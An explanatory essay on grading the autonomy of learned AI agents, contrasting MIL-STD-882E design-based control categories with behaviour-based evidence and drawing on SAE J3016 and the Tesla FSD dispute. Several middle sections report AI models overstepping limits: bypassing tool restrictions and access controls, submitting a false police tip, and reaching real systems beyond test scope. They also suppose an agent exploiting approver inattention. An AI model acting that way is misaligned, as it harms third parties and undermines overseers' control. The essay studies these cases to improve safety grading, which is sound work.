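# Grading the autonomy of learned agents by what they do instead of how they are designed

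## What is an autonomy grade, and what does it decide?

An autonomy grade rates how much control a piece of software has over something that could hurt people or destroy property. Engineers who build weapons and other dangerous machinery use these grades to decide how thoroughly to check the software before anyone relies on it. Software that can open a fuel valve by itself gets more analysis and testing than software that only draws a graph of fuel use. Engineers normally base the grade on the software's design, meaning what it connects to and who or what can stop it.

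This works fairly well for conventional programs, whose instructions people write line by line. A learned agent is software that acts towards a goal and learns its behaviour from data. Its makers can observe what it does much more easily than they can predict its behaviour from its design. Assessors could therefore give it a behaviour-derived grade, based on tests, trials and records of what it does. The usual kind is a design-derived grade, based on architecture, interfaces and intended use. AI developers already rely partly on observed ability in their safety policies, which can require stronger safeguards when an AI reaches a measured level of ability.

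In a hypothetical case, a learned agent manages a ship's fuel system. About 200 times a day it proposes a command to a valve or a pump, and an officer approves or refuses each one. A pressure trip that works independently of the agent can also stop the flow. The worst outcome is a fire that kills someone. By design, the agent has little control over that outcome because it cannot move a valve without the officer's approval. In practice, its control depends on how carefully the officer still reads proposals after reviewing 150 of them that day.

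### The scheme in MIL-STD-882E

One detailed scheme for grading software by its control is in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, traced the software part to an American joint-service handbook of 2010 and a NATO guide of 2008 on computing systems in munitions. Smith also described the procedure in four steps. Analysts start with a hazard they have identified, determine how much control the software has over it, combine that with the severity of the possible accident to decide how much checking the software needs, and then review whether the project did the checking and what it found.

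An autonomy grade applies to a single function, not to a whole product. If the fuel agent also wrote the daily fuel log, the log-writing would get its own grade.

Severity has four categories, and any one of the listed harms is enough to put an accident in its category:

- Catastrophic (1): death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
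- Critical (2): permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- Marginal (3): an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- Negligible (4): anything milder.

The other half of the scheme is the control category, a grade from 1 to 5 for the software's control over the hazard. The grade depends largely on the control entity, the person or mechanism that is supposed to detect a bad command and stop it. The table describes each category in plain words and gives a version of the fuel agent that would fit it.

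| Control category | What the software does | A fuel agent that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no prearranged way for anyone or anything to detect a fault and step in before the accident | Opens valves itself, and no trip can act in time |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays a warning on which an operator must act at once | Opens valves itself, and the pressure trip has time to stop the flow |
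| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions; either way, several independent protections cover each hazardous condition | Proposes commands, an officer completes them, and independent protections cover every known route to a fire |
| 4, influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | Forecasts next week's fuel use |
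| 5, no safety impact | Controls nothing hazardous and neither supplies nor carries safety-significant information | Tidies the layout of old fuel reports |

The numbering is counterintuitive because 1 means the most control. A lower number is therefore a stricter grade, which attributes more authority to the agent and so requires more assurance.

Combining the control category with the severity gives the software criticality index, again from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most checking:

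| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index sets a level of rigor, which is the set of analysis and test tasks the project must perform. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires in-depth safety-specific testing, as well as analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. Index 5 requires nothing once safety engineers have agreed that the function does not affect safety.

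A project may leave the tasks undone, but the Department of Defense then requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The program manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk. The index shows where the checking effort should go. It does not measure risk, because it leaves out the likelihood of an accident, and a low number does not mean the design is unacceptable.

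### Grading the fuel agent

A fatal fire is catastrophic, so only the first column of the matrix applies. An agent that only informed the officer would be in category 4 and have index 3. Category 3 gives index 2, and categories 2 and 1 both give index 1, which requires analysis of the code. For this hazard, then, the required work depends on whether the agent is in category 3 or category 2, but not on whether it is semi-autonomous (category 2) or fully autonomous (category 1).

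The easier grade, category 4, seems a poor fit for a hazard that can kill. It covers "safety-related" information, and the Department of Defense's definitions apply that term only to accidents of marginal or negligible severity. US Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) concluded in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that category 3 is the best grade available when the hazard is catastrophic and the software controls hazardous hardware or supplies safety-critical information. They recommended it as the goal for every such function, partly because they thought a machine-learning function probably couldn't complete the full index 1 tasks. A project with a learned component therefore has a strong reason to claim category 3.

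Two analysts reading the same drawings could disagree about whether the fuel agent deserves a 3. The officer has to complete each command, which satisfies half of the definition. The other half requires redundant, independent protections against each defined hazardous condition, and the ship has one pressure trip. If the trip reacts only to excess pressure, it will do nothing about a tank that overflows at normal pressure. A lenient analyst counts the officer and the trip together and gives the agent a 3. A strict analyst checks each way a fire could start, finds one that the trip does not cover, and gives it a 2.

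Neither of them has to account for how often the officer refuses a bad proposal, because the officer counts by being in the design. Optional guidance at the back of the standard comes closer to addressing this, with example criteria for rating discovered defects. A defect is a medium risk if it leaves two "independent functioning interlocks or human actions" between the system and a catastrophe, a serious risk if it leaves one, and a high risk if it leaves no interlock. If a defect makes the fuel agent propose a dangerous command, the officer and the trip remain, assuming the trip covers the condition, so the risk is medium. If the officer approves everything without reading it, only the trip remains, and the same defect in the same design is a serious risk.

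Some users of the standard do assign a probability to human error. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a US Air Force test centre, does so in its local rules, *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). It puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1, and limits how improbable an analyst may call an accident when a person is one of the main safeguards. That limit applies to the centre's general hazard analysis. Its software control categories, which it copies from the standard with letters in place of numbers, contain no such figure.

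### Why control stands in for probability

For most hazards, the Department of Defense defines risk as severity combined with probability, and it prefers measured rates to verbal judgement where representative data exist. Its example scale runs from "frequent", a chance of at least one in ten, down to "improbable", less than one in a million. An engineer can often place a valve on this scale because the manufacturer has sold thousands of them and knows how many have stuck.

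Section 4.4 does not use this method for software. It says that determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". The reasons it gives are that software is generally specific to one application and that engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they would for hardware. The assessment instead uses severity and the degree of control that the software has over the hardware.

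The substitution is sensible when nobody knows how often a program will err. The cautious course is then to assume that it will err and to examine what would keep the error from causing harm. Analysts can do that from drawings, before the software has run. The drawback is that two functions with the same connections and safeguards get the same category, even if one errs every week and the other once in ten years.

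Grading by behaviour reopens that choice. The fuel agent makes 200 proposals a day, or 73,000 a year, and the ship can log each one with the officer's answer and the result. Section 4.4 rules out this kind of historical data about a software function as a basis. The log may show how often the agent proposes something dangerous, which is an estimate of the missing failure rate. It may also show how often the officer stops a dangerous proposal, which is evidence about control. An agent that rarely errs can still have almost complete control over the outcome if the officer approves whatever appears on the screen. A good safety record may therefore be strong evidence that the risk is low, but it does little to justify a lenient control category.

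Logging does not solve another problem correctly raised in section 4.4, which is that a record describes one version of the software in one setting. A retrained agent may behave differently under the same name.

### What the present text allows

Several passages of the standard allow for observed behaviour. The Department of Defense defines the control category as an assignment of a function's autonomy, authority and fault tolerance "in context with its system behavior". In 2012 that phrase probably referred to how the surrounding system responds to the software, not to a record of what the software did. Even on that reading, the context includes what the officer and the trip do in practice.

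Operating experience can change a system's assessed risk, but it doesn't change the control category. Once a system is in service, accident reports and user feedback may show that a known risk is higher or lower than people had thought, and the responsible authority then has to accept the revised risk. The categories are re-evaluated when older software joins a larger system of systems. Analysts are then supposed to examine the software's functional and physical interfaces for new ways it could contribute to an accident, so the re-evaluation also relies on design evidence.

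Under a general rule that is not specific to software, projects must validate the effectiveness of every safeguard they select, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. If the ship's builders rely on the officer's approval as a safeguard, they must provide some evidence that it works. The rule does not specify how much evidence they need, or what should happen to the control category if the evidence is bad.

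A defence organisation could fill this gap without waiting for a new edition, because the standard permits tailored tables with formal approval. Under the guidance, a tailored matrix should require at least as much checking as the original, which favours using behaviour to make a grade stricter rather than to relax it. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, for example, sorts the tasks into three tiers and treats software risk classed as serious in the standard as high, so a function with index 2 appears to need code analysis there as well. Under those rules, grading the fuel agent 3 instead of 2 would not reduce the checking it needs.

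### Revision of the standard

The version now in force is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. The official source for the text is ASSIST, the Defense Department's online database of standards (Heaphy, 2026, *Defense Standardization Program Townhall*). Change 1 was meant to add requirements on harm to civilians. It did not alter the software scheme in section 4.4, which is absent from the list of amendments in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). The Arnold Engineering Development Complex still cited Change 1 in May 2026, with the same five categories and the same matrix values.

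A larger revision has been under discussion since 2021, when the Pentagon chartered a working group to recommend whether to revise the standard, replace parts of it or cancel it in favour of a civilian one. The group identified 31 candidate standards from outside government and found one, from the engineering society SAE International, worth a full evaluation. Hales reported that the group rejected it in December 2022, partly because its guidance on analysing hardware, software and people was too thin.

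The group's technical members then reviewed MIL-STD-882E and listed 62 gaps. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, gave that count in October 2024 without publishing the list, so it is unclear whether the control categories are among the gaps. The Pentagon's chief AI office does appear on the group's organisation chart. Version F will follow only if the working group recommends it and the Defense Standardization Council approves it, and version G would come after that. No draft of version F appears to be public as of December 2026.

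### Ability, conduct and authority

MIL-STD-882E has no vocabulary for what a learned agent might do beyond its intended use. Four terms fill the gap.

Capability is what an agent can do when someone gives it a task and equips it properly. The fuel agent might be able to work out a sequence of valve commands that starts a fire without setting off the pressure trip, but that does not mean it would ever do so.

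Propensity is how often an agent does something in given circumstances when it is free not to. When the ship is behind schedule, for example, it could be the share of occasions on which the fuel agent proposes a faster transfer that skips a check. The circumstances are part of the definition, so a rate measured in calm weather with full tanks may not hold in a storm.

Affordances are the tools, permissions and access that a deployment gives an agent. The fuel agent is allowed to propose commands but not to execute them. If a technician leaves it connected to the maintenance console, it can move valves directly, so its affordances have grown even though the agent itself has not changed. Affordances are the factor that reviewers can assess best in a design review, as long as the ship still matches its drawings.

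Effective authority is the control an agent has over outcomes in practice, regardless of its design. It depends on the agent's affordances and on what the people and devices around it actually do. Suppose the officer has come to approve every proposal within a second or two. The agent then in practice controls the valves, and only the pressure trip can still stop a bad command. Category 2 fairly describes this arrangement, although the ship's documents list it as category 3.

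## Why might a grade taken from the design be wrong for a learned agent?

An analyst who puts software in a control category is predicting what would happen if the software issued a dangerous command. Categories 2 and 3 are correct only if the safeguards would stop that command in time. Even an analyst who chooses category 4 is predicting that nobody will need to act on the software's information to avoid an accident.

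If the fuel agent gets a 3, the analyst is relying on at least these predictions:

- The officer will have time to notice a bad proposal and will in fact notice it.
- The pressure trip does not depend on the agent, so a single error cannot defeat both.
- The officer and the trip between them cover every way a fuel command could start a fire.

A wiring diagram is good evidence that the trip has its own sensor, but it is poor evidence that the officer is paying attention, and it cannot show that every way to start a fire has been listed.

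Predictions based on a design can fail for conventional software too, since an officer can get bored with a fuel calculator. But a programmer wrote the calculator's rules, and an analyst can trace which inputs lead to which commands. A learned agent's possible outputs are much harder to list, and retraining can change them while every interface stays the same. The grade can then become wrong without anything prompting someone to redraw the design diagram.

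### Approval can become a formality

An officer needs three hours and twenty minutes to review the 200 daily proposals at one minute each, but less than seven minutes at two seconds each. The design diagram is the same in both cases, so the grade taken from it is also the same.

Software companies already face a version of this problem, because AI agents now write code that people are supposed to review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that these reviews turn into rubber-stamping because the code looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes more effort than reviewers can spare. The paper also recommends that independent agents do most of the reviewing, so it has a reason to stress human reviewers' failings. A fuel officer's job is also easier in one respect, because a valve command is one line and a code change may run to hundreds. Still, an agent that learned from good fuel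 plans may produce bad ones that look much like them, and the officer has to find these among thousands of harmless proposals. Experimenters can measure how often approvers catch such errors, but they can learn very little about it from the presence of an approval button.

### The agent can reach an outcome by an unlisted route

Hazard analysis starts from a list of things that could go wrong. Suppose the fuel agent can also write maintenance requests. A valve sticks during a transfer, and the agent asks an engineer to open the bypass by hand. The engineer does so, and the officer never sees a fuel command. This can happen without the agent wishing to cause harm, if it keeps looking for ways to finish the transfer and the designers have overlooked one.

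Real agents have got past restrictions in this way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models during tests and internal work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also reached data that was supposed to require an access token or a fee, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool.

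Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out on 18 July when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, Associated Press). In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

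Anthropic's cases show that a restriction can appear in a design without confining the agent. The page-fetching tool had limits that a diagram would have shown, and the model got around them. A diagram might also show an instruction to stop before submitting a form as a boundary, although the model can still submit the form. Nobody had given these systems a control category, however, and a false form is much less serious than a fuel fire. The cases also can't show how often this happens, since Anthropic chose them because something had gone wrong.

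Sometimes a documented limit does not exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anyone grading the exercises from that description would have wrongly concluded that the models could not reach real organisations.

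Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The models had kept to the exercises they were given, and in some cases had tried to stop. A wider search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or worse severity. These incidents look rare, but a rare event may still matter a great deal when the worst outcome could be a death.

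The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on while Claude Mythos 5 tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The open connection did not enforce that scope. The model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often this would happen in normal use.

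### One model can serve functions that analysts graded separately

MIL-STD-882E grades one function at a time. This is reasonable when each function has its own code, as in the fictional system that the US Navy engineers Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards used to test their methods. In that system, two robots carried hazardous packages to a single recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counted as catastrophic. One neural network recognised the recipient, another controlled the robot's movements, and statistical methods helped plan the mission. The analysts had to list on their worksheet which algorithm supported each function.

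A single general model on the ship might propose the valve commands, write the daily log and summarise the tank readings for the officer. An analyst could give the commands a 3 and the log a 5 without noticing that the same model produces both.

Suppose the model misreads a full tank as half empty. It proposes adding fuel, and its summary shows plenty of room in the tank. The officer carefully checks the proposal against the summary and approves it. The same error has corrupted both the command and the information used to check it, even though the diagram shows them as separate boxes.

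Careful design reviewers could catch this by asking where the summary comes from, but the effects of updates are harder to catch. If the ship's software supplier retrains the model to write better logs, the model's fuel proposals may also change. Nobody would have a reason to check the valves again if the change notice mentioned only the logs.

### The pressure to add a check

A project with a learned function has a strong reason to claim category 3, because it can then skip the code analysis that category 2 requires when an accident could kill someone.

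For conventional software, engineers read the source code and run tests that satisfy measures such as modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if a program opens a valve when the tank is low and the pump is on, one pair of tests must change only the tank level and another only the pump, and the decision must change within each pair.

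A neural network has few written decisions of this kind. Its code mostly multiplies and adds, and its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers could test every line of that code without learning when the network will propose a dangerous transfer. Nagy and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the methods then available could not analyse a trained system. Testing every possible input is impossible for some designs, and for the rest it would take an impractical amount of computing time even for small systems.

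They thought that, unless someone developed new methods, the most effective remedy was to make the learned function less important to safety. A project could do this by reducing the severity of the worst accident or by moving the function to a less strict category. They recommended that developers document whether the design could include a human, or conventional hardware or software, as a check. If it could not, developers should describe the function's expected success rate and the quality of its training data, and say whether outsiders would validate them. So evidence about performance matters mainly when a project cannot add a check.

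The advice to add a check is good if the check works. A second trip that detects an overflowing tank makes the ship safer, and the project deserves credit for it. But a project can get the same credit for adding an officer who never refuses anything. It then avoids an analysis it could not have completed, and it doesn't have to find out whether the officer makes any difference.

Nagy and colleagues also found that analysts determine severity, control category and criticality index in the same way whether or not a function is learned. They were right about the procedure, but its result is less reliable for a learned function because the analyst's predictions about attention, independence and coverage are more likely to be wrong.

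### The case for grading by design

Developers can decide how much freedom to give an agent, regardless of its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its grading scheme on this idea. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and sets out five levels according to the user's role. Level 5 is the most autonomous, the reverse of the military numbering.

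| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action |
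| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity logs and can only switch the agent off |

The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels, which is a serious objection to grading by ability alone. A highly capable agent that cannot affect a valve is less of a fire risk than a mediocre one that opens valves directly.

However, approval counts for much less under the scheme than it would for a lenient analyst applying MIL-STD-882E. The fuel agent makes the plans and the officer approves them, which resembles level 4, one step below full autonomy. Feng and colleagues listed rubber-stamping as an open problem at that level. They also raised the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved. They argued that if an agent needs only one simple approval to cause a dangerous result, its risk is similar to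 that of an agent that needs no approval.

To get a proposed "autonomy certificate", a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and a written case that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests before issuing the certificate, rather than take the developer's word for the level. A change to the agent's specifications, such as a new tool, or to its environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

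The proposed tests would let the agent work alone at first, then add help from a user until its success rate reached a set threshold. The least help it needed to reach that threshold would determine its autonomy level. One drawback is that an agent that carries on alone and fails would get a lower level than one that does so and succeeds, although neither waits for permission. For a safety grade, the agent that fails may be the greater concern.

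In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored autonomy from source code, without running the agents. Three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents that use language models. They rated the actions available to each application, the environment it ran in, how its agents interacted, how people were involved and how visible its activity was. Inspecting code takes few resources, avoids the danger of running an unsafe agent, and can begin early in development.

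It also showed that seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user. One application consistently overrode a protective default so that agents could run code outside a sealed-off container.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score was only 0.30 for the actions available to an application. Cihon and colleagues attribute this partly to developers adding their own tools or bringing in other frameworks. This disagreement is a problem for a safety grade because an analyst cannot judge an agent's control over a hazard without knowing what the agent can do.

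Settings can also mislead. When a developer sets human input to "always", an AutoGen agent asks a person after every step. But if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay without hearing from anyone. A careful reader of the code could find the automatic reply, but couldn't tell whether a person who does answer has thought about the question. Cihon and colleagues acknowledged that code inspection misses much of what happens between users and agents, and they presented it as a complement to tests of running systems.

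Enforced permissions are a better argument for grading from the design. If the valve controller accepts commands only from the officer's console, the agent cannot command it directly, whatever the agent tends to do. Behavioural tests cannot give that assurance, because an agent that behaved well in a thousand trials may behave badly in the next.

Anthropic's experience partly supports this argument. The company runs many tests in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors checked transcripts of recent tests and found no model that had broken through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used configuration mistakes but had not compromised any outside system. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports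 that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations after its October findings. Anthropic responded to bad conduct by changing what the models could reach, as someone who favors grading by design would recommend.

However, a permission controls only the channel it applies to. Even if the fuel agent has no connection to the valves, it could still send the officer a misleading explanation or ask an engineer to open a bypass, since it has permission to send both messages.

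The first grade also has to come largely from the design, because a project needs it before there is any behaviour to observe. The grade determines how much analysis and testing to budget for, and it may affect whether the ship gets a second trip, which is much easier to install in a shipyard than after a year at sea. Needing an early grade is no reason to keep it if the ship's records later contradict it. The argument for using the design is also a little weaker for general models than for purpose-built software, since people may have used and tested the model for months before anyone designs a fuel system around it, though they cannot have observed it working on that ship with that officer.

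### Which claims can a design enforce?

Some statements in a design document describe limits that builders can impose. Others are forecasts of what an agent or a person will do, even when the document presents them in the same way. For the fuel agent, the statements might divide up like this:

| Statement in the design document | Can the builders enforce it? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot send commands directly to a valve | Yes | Inspect the installed system and try to send one |
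| No valve moves until the officer presses "approve" | Yes | Test the controller, including what happens if nobody answers |
| The agent cannot change the trip's setting or its sensor readings | Yes | Inspect the connections and test the trip |
| The officer has at least 30 seconds to consider each proposal | Yes, with a forced delay | Test the delay |
| The officer refuses dangerous proposals | No | Trials and records of officers' decisions |
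| The agent stops and asks when its instructions conflict | No | Trials and records of the agent's conduct |
| The hazard list includes every route to a fire | No | Further analysis, near misses and trials that search for new routes |

Builders may fail to enforce a limit that they could have enforced. The lack of internet access in the security exercises was one such limit, and inspecting the actual connection would have given better evidence than reading the instructions. Anyone claiming that a limit holds should therefore check the installed system as well as the design, and check again after maintenance.

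Enforcing a limit may also achieve less than the designers hope. A 30-second delay would take up 100 minutes of the officer's day but could not make the officer read anything. The claim about the hazard list is especially hard to establish, because trials can reveal a missing route but cannot prove that none remains.

An analyst who credits only the claims that builders can enforce would accept that the officer must press the button, but would not assume that the officer does so carefully. The pressure trip would be the only protection that counts, so the fuel agent would be in category 2 with index 1, and its builders would have to provide the code analysis. To claim category 3, they would need evidence that officers refuse dangerous proposals, as well as protections for any route to a fire that the trip does not cover.

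## What happened when driving automation was graded by design intent?

Engineers have had a standard way of grading driving automation since 2014. A car's grade depends on what its manufacturer intends the system to do, so it relies more on the designer's word than a control category does. An analyst using MIL-STD-882E can inspect the connection between the software and the valve, but a manufacturer's intent is much harder for an outsider to check.

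### The six levels

The scheme is SAE J3016, and its current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its six levels differ in how they divide the driving between a person and the system. Higher numbers mean more automation, the reverse of the numbering in MIL-STD-882E.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot continue |
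|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who must be ready to respond |
| 4, high | System | System | System |
| 5, full | System | System | System, on any road a typical driver could manage |

Features at Levels 1 to 4 work only in conditions the manufacturer specifies, such as motorways in good weather. The level applies to a feature, not the whole car, so one car could have a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 4 parking feature.

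Under section 8.2 of J3016, a level is "assigned, rather than measured", and it reflects the manufacturer's design intent. SAE International argues that no complete set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. Poor performance therefore doesn't automatically change the level. A Level 5 feature remains Level 5 after it meets a road it can't handle, and the person who is supposed to take over from a Level 3 feature keeps that role even when asleep. By the same reasoning, an officer who had stopped reading the fuel agent's proposals would still count as its approver.

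In Section 8.2, SAE International also states that a test vehicle has the level its makers intend for the finished product. Companies that develop driverless cars put a test driver in the seat to watch the road and intervene. If the level depended on how people operated the car, every prototype with a test driver would be Level 2, which SAE International states is wrong.

The levels impose no requirements, and SAE International warned against using them to judge safety, but American regulators still attached consequences to them. The 2016 federal policy made manufacturers responsible for determining the level of their own systems, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, would review each level and tell the manufacturer if it disagreed.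 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) applied its rules for autonomous vehicles to levels 3, 4 and 5.

### What Level 2 spared Tesla

Tesla has used the name Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2016. By November 2020 a few customers were testing the FSD beta on public roads. Tesla told the DMV in a letter that month that the feature "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". By September 2021 the programme reportedly had about 2,000 customers.

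Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?*, explained which California rules would have applied if the beta had been classified above Level 2. Only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees could test an autonomous vehicle on the state's roads, and designees had to drive the manufacturer's car. Tesla had a permit for testing with a driver, but it would not have covered customers driving their own cars. The beta would then have counted as a deployment, which needed a separate permit, and Widen and Koopman found no sign that Tesla had applied for one. Classifying the beta as Level 2 avoided these requirements. The fuel agent's supplier has a similar motive for claiming category 3.

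### The argument that the beta was Level 4

Koopman (2021), an automotive safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, first presented the problem as a dilemma in *Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?*. If Tesla really intended a Level 2 product, its advertising might get it into trouble with the Federal Trade Commission. If it intended the car to eventually drive without supervision, the feature was already Level 4 and the rules for testing applied.

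Later that month Koopman and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argued that FSD should be classified as Level 4. They compared Tesla's description of FSD with the definition in J3016, phrase by phrase. Tesla had written that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". At Level 2 the driver has to watch for hazards and respond to them, so a system designed to need no action from the driver could not be Level 2. Tesla also expected FSD to work in "almost all circumstances", which fits Level 4 better than Level 5.

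Tesla's letters to the DMV did not change Widen and Koopman's minds. Tesla wrote that the system was rooted in Level 2 capability, but that describes what the car could do at the time, and the level depends on what its makers intend. In a second letter, in December 2020, Tesla classed a "final release" to the public as Level 2 but gave no level for the beta. Widen and Koopman found no unambiguous statement in the correspondence that the beta was Level 2.

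In Tesla's defense, the same description of FSD made unsupervised use conditional on regulators' approval and on reliability far beyond that of human drivers. It could reasonably be read as describing two products, a supervised one that customers already had and a driverless one that might follow. J3016 does not specify when successive versions of the same software become a different feature. But Tesla called its customers beta testers and selected who could take part, which is how a company treats a prototype, and this is probably the best evidence against the two-product reading.

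In December 2021, *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, reached the same conclusion about California but relied less on J3016. This made the argument stronger, because the edition of J3016 that California's regulations cited did not yet contain the sentence about test drivers.

Walker Smith distinguished a system's functional level, which its developer assumes it can achieve now, from its aspirational level, which the developer hopes it will reach. FSD was functionally a driver assistance system, as Tesla had told the DMV, and aspirationally an automated one. California's law covered vehicles with the capability to drive without a person's active control or monitoring, but it also provided for test drivers who monitor the vehicle. Those provisions would apply to nothing if the law excluded every car that needed a monitor. Walker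 Smith therefore took "capability" to include driving that is not yet safe, much as some children can drive a car but perhaps not safely.

### What the regulators did

The DMV filed a complaint against Tesla over its advertising, citing the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" among its main evidence (The Drive, 2022). The DMV dates the formal accusations to November 2023. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about both names for years and was violating the company's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

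An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla. The DMV adopted the findings that December (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and said it would suspend the dealer licence only if Tesla failed to deal with its use of "Autopilot" within 60 days. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla also sued to reverse the ruling, in a complaint dated 13 February 2026 that accused the DMV of "wrongfully and baselessly" calling it a false advertiser (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving'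 false advertising ruling*).

The DMV's case relied on the same "no action required" sentence that Widen and Koopman had cited as an honest statement of a Level 4 design. The DMV considered it a misleading statement about driver assistance, because cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles then and still could not in 2026. Koopman's dilemma had included this outcome, but with a different agency as the enforcer.

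The DMV considered what the cars could do when it judged Tesla's wording, but it did not use that to assign a level. FSD was still Level 2 in August 2026, when some owners were using it for 95% of their trips (TechSpot, 2026, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*). Tesla also changed the name to suit the level in Europe, where it renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The new name could help Tesla win approval in the EU and the UK under United Nations regulation R171 (Salisbury, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*).

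Observed behaviour had a more direct effect on Waymo, whose robotaxis have no driver. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California after some of them drove into an active construction closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Walford, 2026, *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*). The order restricted where the cars could go but did not need to change their Level 4 classification, because a car's level does not depend on how well it drives.

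California decides which cars fall under its autonomous vehicle rules by their design intent, though how those cars behave can affect what they are allowed to do afterwards. A Level 2 car stays outside those rules however it behaves, but NHTSA can investigate crashes at any level of automation. In 2021, for example, NHTSA was investigating Tesla collisions with emergency vehicles that had injured 17 people and killed one.

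### Would measuring performance have helped?

The critics in this dispute mostly did not argue for grading by behaviour. Widen and Koopman accepted that design intent determines the level, but argued that Tesla had misdescribed its own design intent. They pointed out that a system can be Level 4 without being particularly competent or safe.

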